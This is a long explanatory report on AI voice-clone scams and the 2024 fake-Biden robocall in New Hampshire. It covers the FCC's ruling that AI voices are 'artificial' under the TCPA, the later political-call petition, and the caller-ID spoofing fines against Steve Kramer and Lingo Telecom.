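# Ashley Belanger, AI voice cloning, election robocalls and the FCC

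## Belanger's reporting on cloned voices and the call to New Hampshire voters

A voice clone is speech that software generates to sound like a particular person, using a sample of that person's voice. Criminals have used voice clones to cheat companies and families since at least 2019. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a political consultant, Steve Kramer, used one in a robocall, an automatically dialled call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Thousands of people in the state heard a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urge them not to vote. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks in the United States, confirmed that the country's robocall law covers AI voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state charges.

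Ashley Belanger is a senior policy reporter at Ars Technica, an American technology news site, with a stated interest in the social effects of technology policy. MIT's *Ashley Belanger* lists the reporter in the 2020 class of the university's science-writing programme, with a Knight Science Journalism project fellowship in 2020–21. The fellowship's biography, Knight Science Journalism @MIT's *Ashley Belanger*, describes an investigative journalist who tracks how science informs social policy. At that time, Belanger covered subjects including child marriage policy and conditions at Florida domestic violence centres during the pandemic.

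A search found no articles by Belanger on the Biden robocall, the FCC's ruling or election deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images of real people). Jon Brodkin, a colleague of Belanger's, wrote the Ars Technica stories of 1 February, 23 May and 21 August 2024 on the robocall and the FCC. Ars Technica had earlier covered cloned voices in "Thousands scammed by AI voices mimicking loved ones in emergencies" (6 March 2023). This report credits that article only to Ars Technica because Belanger's authorship is unconfirmed.

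### How a voice clone is made

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a process that uses two neural networks. An encoder reduces the voice sample to a compact representation of the speaker's tone, accent, cadence, inflection and even breathing patterns. A decoder then applies that representation to new material. It can turn text into speech in the speaker's voice, or it can change the voice in a recording of somebody else while keeping the words, a technique called voice style transfer.

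*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted attacks, reports that cloning a voice takes under 30 seconds of audio. Scammers often take the audio from social media or secretly record the person during an earlier scam call, according to KEYT, a California television station. Recordings of a sitting president are plentiful. ElevenLabs, the company whose software produced the fake Biden voice, has offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

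In two earlier experiments, people distinguished real voices from cloned ones with 70.4% and 73% accuracy. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) gives reasons to think those scores are too high. The clones were made with tools less advanced than the best commercial ones, and the experimenters asked only whether a voice was real, not whose it was. The 2024 study used ElevenLabs clones, included more than 200 speakers and tested both questions. Its participants could not consistently identify the AI recordings, even though they knew they were taking part in a listening test, unlike someone answering the phone on a Sunday evening. Henry Ajder, a consultant on AI-generated media, told KEYT, "I struggle with it. Most people do."

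### Voice-clone scams

The early frauds that drew attention targeted companies. According to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats*, callers in 2019 used a clone of a German chief executive's voice to get $243,000 from a British energy subsidiary, and the money went to Mexico through a Hungarian shell account. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* places what appears to be the same case, a €220,000 loss in the same year, in the United Arab Emirates. A year later, fraudsters used a clone of a director's voice and forged emails to take $35 million from a bank.

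By 2023 the targets included parents and grandparents. The Ars Technica article of that March drew on a Washington Post story that included the case of Benjamin Perkin, which Boing Boing (2023) also retold. A man posing as a lawyer phoned Perkin's parents and told them that their son had been in a car accident that killed an American diplomat. He then put on the line a voice that sounded like their son's. The parents sent $21,000 through a Bitcoin machine to cover legal fees. They said afterwards that the call had seemed unusual, but they could not shake the feeling that they had spoken to their son.

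The Post also found little legal precedent for holding the companies that make the software responsible for what customers do with it. Similarly, in the New Hampshire case, the FCC penalized the man who ordered the call and a phone company that carried it, but ElevenLabs paid nothing.

The Post cited Federal Trade Commission figures for 2022 showing more than 5,100 phone scams by callers posing as friends or relatives, with losses of over $11 million. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) puts 2025 losses from "distress" scams, in which criminals mimic a loved one in an emergency, at more than $5 million. These figures don't show that losses fell, because they measure different things. The 2022 figure includes every caller who posed as a friend or relative, with or without a cloned voice, while Trend Micro, which sells security software, ties its figure to voice cloning.

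The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) reports far larger totals. Its internet crime report for 2025, the first with a section on AI, counted 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 a complaint, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of that to investment fraud, which has little to do with fake relatives. That leaves roughly $261 million for everything else, including family emergency scams. Older adults lost $352 million of the total, according to AARP, the American association for older people. The FBI said its AI figures may be too low, which seems likely, since victims who never suspect a clone won't report one. Nobody has a clean count of losses from voice clones, as the $893 million covers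 far more than that and the $5 million is probably too narrow.

### The call of 21 January 2024

The New Hampshire call also used a cloned voice, but to influence votes rather than to obtain money. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the agency's final decision to fine Kramer, gives the fullest account of the call. It draws on emails, text messages, subpoenaed records and an interview investigators held with Kramer on 29 February 2024.

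Kramer had worked on political campaigns for decades and claimed to have handled those of 59 members of Congress. On Friday 19 January he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that phones lists of people with recorded messages, for a robocall on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools. Carpenter was a street magician from New Orleans, and the FCC calls him only "Individual-1". He ran the script through ElevenLabs and emailed back two versions of the recording at 10:13, so the imitation of the president's voice took at most an hour and sixteen minutes to make. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 for it through Venmo, a payment app.

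At first, only the press had identified the tool used to clone the voice. In its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office acknowledged that state investigators still could not confirm that identification on 6 February. The FCC later accepted it, citing an analysis by the voice-security company Pindrop and an NBC News interview with Carpenter.

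Kramer told investigators that he wrote the script himself. He included "malarkey" because it is Biden's catchphrase and gets people's attention. The voice complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democratic and nonpartisan voters into their primary. It then said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and later, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." This was false, since voting in the primary does not prevent anyone from voting in the general election. It also mattered more than it might have in another year, because Biden's supporters in New Hampshire had to write in his name by hand. A group of them was campaigning to get people to do so, and each Democrat who stayed home was quite likely a lost write-in vote.

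Kramer still needed a false number to show on recipients' caller ID, a practice called spoofing. He wanted a New Hampshire number because, he said, residents are more likely to answer a local call. He also wanted the number to belong to someone from the write-in campaign, so he looked up its committee in the Federal Election Commission's public filings and found the treasurer. The FCC's documents don't name her, but Keith (2024), in *New Hampshire investigates a robocall that was made to sound like Biden*, had already identified her on the radio two days after the call as Kathy Sullivan, a Democratic activist. Popular Science noted that she was also a former chair of the state party. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a last sentence to the recording, telling people to phone Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

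The file name of the list Kramer supplied described New Hampshire Democratic voters in the 2020 presidential primary. He gave instructions to start calling at 6:15 on Sunday evening and to play the message to both people and answering machines. At about 6:17, a man called Sullivan about a political call he had just received from her number. She told him she had not called, and shrugged it off. By eight o'clock, while she was out at dinner, she had received ten more calls from numbers she did not know. She called one back, and a woman said that President Biden had called her, that the caller ID had shown the name of Sullivan's spouse, and that she wanted to be taken off the list. Sullivan spent that night and all of Monday trying to correct the message. On Monday morning she reported it to the attorney general's office as an attempt at voter suppression.

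Voice Broadcasting had made the calls with equipment belonging to Life Corporation, a Texas company under the same ownership. Life passed the calls to Lingo Telecom, which put them on the public phone network. The Industry Traceback Group, the telephone industry's consortium for finding the origin of robocalls, first traced the calls to Lingo. Lingo identified Life as the source, and Life's answers to a subpoena led to Voice Broadcasting and its client. When the attorney general, John Formella, announced on 6 February that his office had found the source, he named Life and an individual, Walter Monk, but not Kramer. Kramer's name became public on 23 February, when Carpenter told NBC News who had hired him. Three days later, Kramer publicly took responsibility. He maintained that neither the calling company nor Carpenter had known what he was doing.

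### How many calls

Published counts range from under 4,000 to 25,000, partly because they are counts of different things. Two of the figures below come from the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which formally proposed a fine against Lingo and allowed the company to reply. Another comes from Rogers's (2024) New Hampshire Public Radio story, *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas*.

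| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "25k range" | Calls Kramer asked for on 19 January | Kramer's email, in the FCC order |
| 5,000 to 25,000 | Early estimate by Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service | New Hampshire Attorney General's Office |
| Roughly 20,000 | People reached, as reported on 6 February | Rogers |
| 5,000 | People Kramer recalled sending the message to | Kramer's interview, in the FCC order |
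| 9,581 | Calls that Voice Broadcasting placed through Life | Life's subpoena response, in the FCC order |
| 3,978 | Calls that Lingo put on the network, by its March records | Lingo's call records, in the FCC notice |
| 13,235 | Lingo's revised figure from May | Late disclosure, in the FCC notice |

The best count of the calls is 9,581. It came from Life, whose equipment placed them, and the FCC relied on it in both proceedings. The 25,000 figure is the size of Kramer's order and, by coincidence, the top of an outside estimate, not a count of calls made. The 3,978 calls are part of the 9,581. The other 5,603 presumably reached the network through other phone companies, since the FCC wrote in its order that Life passed the calls to "originating providers", in the plural.

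Shortly before the FCC released its notice in May 2024, Lingo revised its figure, disclosing that it had signed 13,235 calls from Life showing Sullivan's number. That is more than the supposed total for all companies combined. The disclosure came too late for FCC staff to check, and the agency left it out of the proposed fine. The FCC's order against Kramer that September still used 9,581. If Lingo was right, the true number of calls is higher, but the two FCC documents don't establish whether it was.

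### What Kramer said he was doing

Kramer told the Associated Press in February 2024 that he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI and did not want to change the result of the primary. In a story published in June, Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying "Maybe I'm a villain today," but he thought the country would end up with a better democracy because of what he did. In a radio interview, he compared himself to a tester who gets through airport security to expose its flaws.

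Some of the evidence fits this. Kramer told investigators that he chose Sullivan for her media contacts and knew she would "blow it up", which suggests he wanted the call to be noticed. News coverage began the next morning, and the FCC ruled on AI voices eighteen days after the call.

Kramer's other actions fit poorly with a security test or a demonstration. Security testers normally report the flaws they find, but Kramer kept quiet for about a month, until Carpenter exposed him. On the Monday after the call, he texted Carpenter a link to a news article with the message "shhhhhhh". He told Carpenter by phone that nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed. According to Carpenter, Kramer also asked him to delete their emails. A harmless message in Biden's voice, or one that ended with an admission that it was fake, would have demonstrated the technology just as well. Kramer instead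 wrote a message telling people not to vote, and sent it to the people most likely to vote in that primary.

Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman running against Biden for the nomination, to get Phillips onto the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. A poor showing for the Biden write-in would have helped Phillips. Kramer said that he acted alone and without the Phillips campaign's knowledge, and the FCC's order sets out no evidence to the contrary, so the connection suggests only a possible motive.

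Kramer disputed that he had suppressed turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in, according to an earlier Associated Press story in Fortune (2024). This is a weak argument about the call's effect, because some voters could have stayed home even though Biden won by a wide margin, and it has no bearing on what Kramer intended. He may well have wanted both the publicity and the disruption. In the February interview with investigators, he came close to arguing that the disruption did people good, saying that anyone who took offence at the call probably had more motivation to vote.

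## When a cloned voice is "artificial" under the robocall law

The New Hampshire message was a recording, and American law had restricted recorded calls for more than thirty years. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) limits calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the FCC announced that AI voices, including voice clones, count as artificial. It did so in a declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which explains how existing law applies and makes no new rule. The ruling put AI voices under the same conditions as any other artificial voice, though it led to headlines that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal.

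### What the TCPA restricts

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* sets different rules for different phone lines. A caller needs consent to use an artificial or prerecorded voice on a mobile phone, an emergency line, a line to a patient's room in a hospital or care home, or any service that charges the recipient for the call. Home landlines have the same basic protection, but the FCC has much more freedom to make exceptions for them.

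The person receiving the call must consent beforehand. An August 2024 FCC notice with the same title as the ruling explains that people can agree to informational calls orally or in writing, but advertising and telemarketing calls need written consent. Emergency calls don't need consent. Congress later added an exception for calls collecting debts owed to the government, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2020.

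The FCC may exempt calls to home landlines if they have no commercial purpose, or if they are commercial but carry no advertisement and do not harm privacy. It exempted both kinds in 1992, reasoning that calls that aren't selling anything intrude less on the people the law protects. Political calls come under the non-commercial exemption.

The FCC's power to exempt calls to mobile phones is narrower. It can exempt only calls that are free to the recipient, and it has decided that a call isn't free if it uses up any of the recipient's allotted minutes. Since a 2019 amendment, every exemption for either kind of line must also specify who may call, whom they may call and how many times they may call the same person.

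Even a caller that doesn't need consent usually has to identify itself. The message must begin by naming whoever is responsible for the call and give their phone number before it ends. The caller does not have to disclose that the voice is synthetic.

### How the FCC reached its ruling

On 16 November 2023, two months before the New Hampshire call, the FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls. It wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing restriction and asked for comments. The attorneys general of 26 states replied on 16 January 2024, five days before the call, asking the FCC to treat any AI technology that generates a human voice as an artificial voice. Phone industry groups also asked for explicit guidance, and nobody who commented opposed it. The FCC had largely worked out its answer before the call, though the call may have sped up the ruling. The agency adopted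 the ruling unanimously on 2 February and released it on 8 February, with immediate effect.

The TCPA defines neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded voice". The FCC called cloned speech artificial mainly because "a person is not speaking" the words. This applied whether the software copied a real person or invented a voice. The FCC cited *Trim v. Reward Zone USA*, a 2023 decision in which a federal appeals court described artificial voices as including human-like sounds that originate with AI. The FCC added that a call also uses a prerecorded voice when an AI system plays a message recorded beforehand.

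The FCC also relied on the law's purpose. Congress had found in 1991 that people consider automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, regardless of content or caller. The FCC saw a further danger in cloned voices, which can persuade somebody that a relative needs help. A consent requirement lets people refuse such calls and gives them a reason to be suspicious if one comes anyway.

AI systems that hold a conversation were a harder case because they can listen and reply, but the FCC refused to exempt technology presented as "the equivalent of a live agent" from the restriction on artificial voices. It had rejected a related argument in 2020 about soundboards, systems that let a human agent respond to the person on the line by choosing which recorded clip to play. The FCC decided that the agent's presence did not exempt these calls because they still began with a recorded voice,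 and it applied the same reasoning to conversational AI.

The comparison between soundboard calls and AI conversations is a little loose, because a soundboard call has a human agent and recorded clips, while an AI conversation may have neither. But the FCC hardly needed the comparison, since if a voice is artificial because no person is speaking, a machine that holds a conversation has an artificial voice.

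That reasoning works less well for voice style transfer. Suppose a scammer phones a grandmother and speaks live through software that makes him sound like her grandson. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, the test is whether a real person is speaking in real time. If so, the TCPA may not apply to the scammer's call, though fraud laws still would. But the ruling also covers AI technologies that "resemble human voices", which suggests that the TCPA does apply, so the ruling leaves the question unsettled.

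### Whether AI voices became illegal

The FCC itself encouraged the broad reading with a news release headed "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the agency, was more exact in a statement attached to the ruling, writing that robocalls with cloned voices break the law "unless callers have obtained prior express consent". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs pointed out in *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) that, contrary to media reports, the FCC had not banned the use of AI. More than two years later, the Associated Press story *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) still said the ruling had outlawed robocalls made with voice-cloning tools.

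Three hypothetical calls show how far the consent requirement goes.

Under the TCPA, a dental practice can remind patients of their appointments in a clone of its receptionist's voice if the patients have agreed to automated calls and the message gives the practice's name and number. The law requires the patients' consent but not the receptionist's, so any objection to the copying itself would have to rest on another law.

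A campaign that plays a message in its candidate's cloned voice to voters' mobile phones needs each voter's consent, even if the candidate approved the clone and every word is true. It would also need consent for a message the candidate recorded personally, because the law covers prerecorded voices as well as artificial ones.

If the campaign plays the same file to home landlines, it needs no consent, because the call has no commercial purpose and the FCC's ruling left the exemptions in place. It must still identify itself and stay within the limit on repeated calls. So a campaign could lawfully phone thousands of homes with an AI voice even after the FCC announced that such voices were illegal. If the message is deceptive, the remedy has to come mainly from other laws, such as the false caller ID and voter suppression laws that authorities used against Kramer.

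The TCPA covered Kramer's recording even without a ruling on AI. The audio existed before the calls began, so it counted as a prerecorded voice, as it would have if Kramer had hired an impressionist. The FCC had already punished recorded calls aimed at voters before it ruled on AI voices. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA in 2023.

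### What an unlawful call can cost

The recipient of an unlawful call can sue for any actual financial loss or $500 per violation, whichever is more, and can also ask for a court order to stop the calls. If the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly, the court may triple the award. A state attorney general can seek the same sums on behalf of residents when there is a pattern of unlawful calls.

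The FCC can impose its own fine for each unlawful call. For an intentional violation, the law allows an additional penalty of up to $10,000 and gives the agency four years after the violation, instead of one, to issue its formal notice. Fines go to the government, so a recipient who wants compensation has to sue or rely on a state to do so.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a campaign plays an AI-voice message once to each of 2,000 phones without consent. Of these, 1,400 are mobiles and 600 are home landlines, and the campaign follows the conditions of the landline exemption. Only the mobile calls are unlawful:

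- At $500 a call, the recipients could claim 1,400 × $500 = $700,000.
- If the court tripled every award, they would get 1,400 × $1,500 = $2.1 million.

Any FCC fine would be extra. If the message had advertised a product instead of a candidate, the landline exemption would not have applied, and the basic claim would have risen to 2,000 × $500 = $1 million. All of these sums would be the same whether a human or a computer produced the recording.

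### How much the ruling added

There is a good argument that the ruling added little. The FCC presented it as confirming existing law and had already stated its view in the November inquiry. No commenter disagreed, and a federal appeals court had used similar language. The TCPA already covered recorded messages, and states could already sue under it.

The argument for the ruling is that states want to know what "artificial" means before they decide whether to bring a case, without waiting for a judge to define it. Congress did not define the word when it used it in 1991, so a defendant could have argued that a fluent AI system was closer to a live agent than to the machines Congress had in mind. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks wrote that the FCC should give state attorneys general "the certainty of authority" where it could. Rosenworcel noted that 48 state attorneys general had agreed to work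 with the agency against robocalls.

Each argument is right about a different kind of call. The ruling made no practical difference to a recorded clone like Kramer's, but for AI systems that talk with people, it removed a defence that a court might have taken seriously.

### Whether courts have to follow the FCC

States lost much of that certainty sixteen months later. Under the Hobbs Act, only federal appeals courts can hear direct challenges to the validity of FCC orders. Seven federal circuits had concluded that district courts, where trials take place, must therefore accept the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025).

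The Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three on 20 June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, district courts must interpret the law themselves while giving the agency's interpretation "appropriate respect". The dispute was over faxes, which the TCPA also regulates, and the plaintiffs had lost their class action because of an FCC declaratory ruling. Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts* quotes both the majority and the dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the district court "is not bound by the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA". In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that people who pass up an early chance to challenge an agency's action cannot contest its validity later in an enforcement suit.

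*Supreme Court holds that Hobbs Act does not bind courts* explains that the decision applies to government enforcement as well as private lawsuits. It therefore affects state attorneys general, who must bring their TCPA suits in federal district courts, which no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law. A defendant can now ask the judge to decide anew what "artificial" means. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, describes the judge's task as finding the "best reading" of the statute.

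The FCC's reading is probably the best one for most AI calls. A recorded clone is a prerecorded voice in the ordinary sense, and it would be odd not to call computer-generated speech artificial. A defendant would have a better argument if a live speaker used a voice changer, because the FCC's own reasoning leaves room for doubt about that case. *McLaughlin* could also help plaintiffs, because courts are equally free to read the TCPA more broadly than the FCC does.

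The landline exemption looks safer than the agency's definitions. Congress expressly gave the FCC the power to make exemptions, while *McLaughlin* concerned an agency's interpretation of a statute.

### What the FCC has proposed since

The FCC's August 2024 notice would have gone further than the ruling by requiring callers to disclose their use of AI. Anyone asking for consent to automated calls would have had to explain that the calls might include AI-generated ones. Any call with an AI-generated voice would also have had to say so at the beginning. This second rule would presumably have covered political calls to landlines, where a campaign can now use a cloned voice without getting consent or mentioning AI.

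The FCC's proposal covered only outgoing calls, so a company could still have used AI to answer its phones without the new disclosures. It defined AI-generated calls to include voices and texts made with "predictive algorithms" as well as large language models, and the FCC asked whether this definition was too broad. The agency also asked whether callers should have to get new consent from people who had already agreed to automated calls, and whether a special tone might work as a warning.

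Another part would have protected people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice to talk on the phone. If a voice counts as artificial whenever a person is not speaking, the consent requirement could apply to their calls too. The FCC proposed to exempt these calls on landlines and mobiles, without requiring proof of a disability, if they contained no advertising.

The comment period ended on 25 October 2024, according to *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts*. By late 2026 the FCC had apparently neither adopted the proposal nor withdrawn it. In October 2025 the agency proposed to simplify or remove several other TCPA rules that it considered outdated or possibly harmful to consumers, as Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* describes. One proposal would change the requirement to give a phone number in prerecorded messages.

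On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) confirms that the request included AI-generated voices. Callers would have had to let people opt out and could have called each person no more than three times in 30 days.

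Club for Growth argued that the present rules are outdated and restrict free speech. It told the FCC that automated calls could reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and noted that campaigns can already make such calls to landlines. The last argument has some merit, since the same message can be lawful on a landline and unlawful on a mobile. Congress grouped mobiles with services that charge people for incoming calls, and by 2024 the FCC was asking how many mobile customers still paid for them. But Congress allowed exemptions only for calls that are free to the recipient, so the FCC would have to find that the political calls meet that test, or change its view on calls that use up allotted minutes.

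Opponents were more concerned about how campaigns would use the permission. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) set out the National Consumer Law Center's warning that approval could spread deepfakes of recognizable voices. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, had supported the 2024 ruling. She predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, worried that AI systems conversing with voters could make false promises about a candidate.

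Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still have applied, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that the change could weaken a major deterrent. Under the TCPA, a voter who gets an unwanted AI call on a mobile phone can claim $500 without proving that the caller meant to deceive anybody. Harper's concern is reasonable because the exemption would have removed that claim and left voters to rely on laws that are often harder to enforce.

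The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the petition as pending on 20 October. Eight days later, Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) noted that an FCC spokesperson had reportedly told Reuters the agency had "zero plans" to act on it. The FCC had apparently made no decision by the midterms on 3 November, and political callers still needed consent to play an AI voice in calls to mobile phones.

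## Caller ID spoofing and the federal fines

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 for putting another person's phone number on his recipients' caller ID. It accused Lingo Telecom of wrongly vouching for the false number, and the company settled for $1 million. The agency didn't use the TCPA against either of them, although it had confirmed in February 2024 that the law covers cloned voices.

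The FCC's order against Kramer did not explain why it used the spoofing law rather than the TCPA. Only a year earlier, it had used the TCPA to fine Wohl and Burkman, whose robocalls were also meant to keep people from voting. One reason may be that the false number was easier to prove. A TCPA case would have raised questions about consent and about which calls went to mobiles or landlines, while all of Kramer's calls showed the same false number.

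### What counts as illegal spoofing

The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids causing a caller ID service to send "misleading or inaccurate" information about the caller in order to defraud or harm someone or wrongfully gain something of value. Spoofing without such intent is legal, as when a doctor phones a patient from home and displays the clinic's number.

The caller ID number Kramer chose was inaccurate, since it belonged to Kathy Sullivan's household and she had nothing to do with the calls. The FCC also found it misleading, because the New Hampshire area code made the calls look local. Kramer knew all this because he had looked up the number himself and told Voice Broadcasting to use it.

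Kramer did not place any of the calls, but the law applies to anyone who causes a false number to appear, and the FCC's rule covers doing so "directly, or indirectly". He had supplied the recording, the list of voters, the starting time and the false number. The FCC also cited its 2015 ruling under the TCPA that people initiate a call if they are closely enough involved in placing it. One factor is how far they willfully enabled fraudulent spoofing. A customer who gives a robocall company such detailed instructions is therefore still responsible when the company does the dialling.

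Intent took more work to establish. For intent to defraud, the FCC borrowed from the ordinary law of fraud and looked for a false statement about something important, made by someone who knew it was false and meant to deceive. It found three such statements in the calls, which claimed that Biden had recorded the message, that people needed to save their vote for November, and that phoning Sullivan would get them off the calling list. Fraud victims who sue must normally show that they relied on the falsehood, but the spoofing law doesn't require this. The FCC therefore didn't have to find any voter who stayed home, and Biden's easy win would not have been a defence.

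The FCC also found that Kramer intended to harm both the voters and Sullivan. It has long treated unwanted return calls as a harm to the person whose number a spoofer uses. Kramer told investigators that when he puts a campaign's own number on a robocall, he asks for a line that won't get tied up, because people call back. He gave Sullivan no such warning. His statement is probably the best evidence of intent in the case, because it shows that he expected strangers to phone her, even if he only wanted to publicize the dangers of AI.

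Some of the other evidence is weaker. The FCC wrote that Kramer had admitted believing that voters felt "duped". In the television interview it cited, he was calling for regulations to protect "those same people who thought they were duped". That remark is weak evidence of what he intended beforehand.

### What the cloned voice added

Although a spoofing violation does not depend on what the caller says, the FCC wrote that using a cloned voice with a false number may further demonstrate the caller's intent. In Kramer's case, the clone was one of the three falsehoods, and his use of "malarkey" helped show that he wanted people to believe the voice was real. He had also told investigators that an AI version of a well-known politician's voice produces a "tremendous jump" in responses to polls. The FCC also cited his misuse of AI as a reason for a substantial penalty.

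The clone was not essential to the offence. Kramer would have broken the same law if he had hired an impressionist and displayed Sullivan's number. Displaying his own number would have avoided the offence even with the clone, though the TCPA would still have applied to many of the calls.

The FCC thought the fake presidential voice would have been much less effective if the calls had shown Kramer's own number. Starks (2024) likewise argued in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* that the danger came from combining a cheap voice clone, a false number and a phone company that vouched for the number.

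### How the FCC reached $6 million

The FCC proposed the fine on 23 May 2024 in a notice of apparent liability. All five commissioners approved it, according to an FCC press release (2024). Kramer confirmed by email the next day that he had received the notice, but never answered the allegations. On 26 September the agency adopted a forfeiture order for the full amount. Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented, and the order does not give his reasons.

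The calculation was short:

- The FCC started with $1,000 per spoofed call, the figure it had used in earlier mass-spoofing cases.
- It doubled this to $2,000 because Kramer had acted intentionally, his misconduct was egregious and the calls had caused substantial harm.
- It multiplied $2,000 by 3,000 calls, for a total of $6 million.

The 3,000 calls were a sample, and staff had verified that each one showed Sullivan's number. At the same rate, Kramer's fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19.2 million. The legal maximum was $14,067 per violation, or nearly $135 million for all the calls.

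The FCC explained that checking every call can take a long time and that a sample can produce a fine large enough to punish and deter. It did not say why it stopped at 3,000 calls. Because the rate per call was fixed, the sample size determined the fine, so the $6 million seems to reflect what the agency thought Kramer deserved more than the number of calls he ordered.

### How phone companies vouch for a number

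STIR/SHAKEN is a system that makes false numbers easier to detect. Its name comes from two sets of technical standards, Secure Telephone Identity Revisited and Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs. The TRACED Act of 2019 and FCC rules required phone companies to use the system on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, with some exceptions.

The company that puts a call on the phone network adds a digital signature and an attestation of how much it knows about the caller and the number. Both travel with the call through any companies in between. The recipient's phone company then checks the signature with a digital certificate that identifies the signer. It can use the attestation, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

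There are three levels of attestation:

- A, or full attestation, means that the signing company put the call on the network, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's association with the number.
- B, or partial attestation, means that the company put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the association with the number.
- C, or gateway attestation, means that the company has no relationship with whoever started the call, as can happen with calls from abroad.

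None of these levels covers the content of the call, so a campaign could play a cloned voice from its own number and correctly receive an A.

### Why Lingo's A-level attestations were wrong

Lingo gave an A to all 3,978 calls in its March records. It could identify Life Corporation, its customer of 16 years, but it had not verified any association between Life and Sullivan's number, and none existed. By the definitions above, the calls should have received a B.

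The company gave the FCC two explanations. In February 2024 it said its switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls at the A level. In March it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page form dated 2 July 2021, two days after the STIR/SHAKEN deadline. On it, Life had ticked a box certifying that it would identify its own customers and that it had a verified association with the numbers they used. The FCC said it remained unclear which explanation was accurate.

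Either way, the FCC considered the attestations improper. It held that a phone company cannot use a "generic, blanket, check-the-box" agreement to shift its whole duty to the customer. On the same day as the Kramer notice, it proposed to fine Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 verified calls, without doubling the rate this time. The FCC (2024) called the action "first-of-its-kind" in its announcement.

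Lingo objected that the agency was imposing new rules retroactively, and two of the five commissioners had similar worries. In *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* (2024), Simington wrote that Lingo had probably complied with industry standards, because the FCC had never required more than the company did. He asked whether other phone companies now had to rewrite all their contracts, and what the new contracts should say. He called the action "back-door rulemaking" but supported it because he thought some situations were urgent enough to justify this, provided the FCC then wrote clear rules. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2024), Carr also warned against making rules through enforcement, though he kept an open mind about whether the FCC was doing so here.

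The technical standard supports Lingo in part, because it lists a "business agreement" as one way for a phone company to establish that a customer may use a number, and Lingo had an agreement of sorts. But the company must also have "ascertained" that the customer has permission, and a form from 2021 could not have shown permission to use a number that Kramer picked in 2024. The body that governs STIR/SHAKEN also considers any A-level attestation on an illegally spoofed call improper.

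The FCC therefore had a good case that these attestations were wrong. It had a weaker case that Lingo had fair warning of a fine, because it had no established penalty for a wrong attestation and had to take the $1,000 figure from its spoofing cases.

The FCC probably also overstated what better checks would have achieved when it wrote that they would likely have uncovered the hoax and prevented its consequences. A check on the number could have shown that Life had no right to use it, but would not have revealed that the voice was fake. Calls with a B attestation can still go through, and Lingo handled fewer than half of the 9,581 calls, according to the FCC's figures.

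### The Lingo settlement

Lingo settled on 21 August 2024, so nobody ruled on its objection. The FCC's *Order* (2024) halved the proposed fine to $1 million, payable in four instalments over a year. Lingo admitted the basic facts about the calls and its attestations but did not admit breaking the rules.

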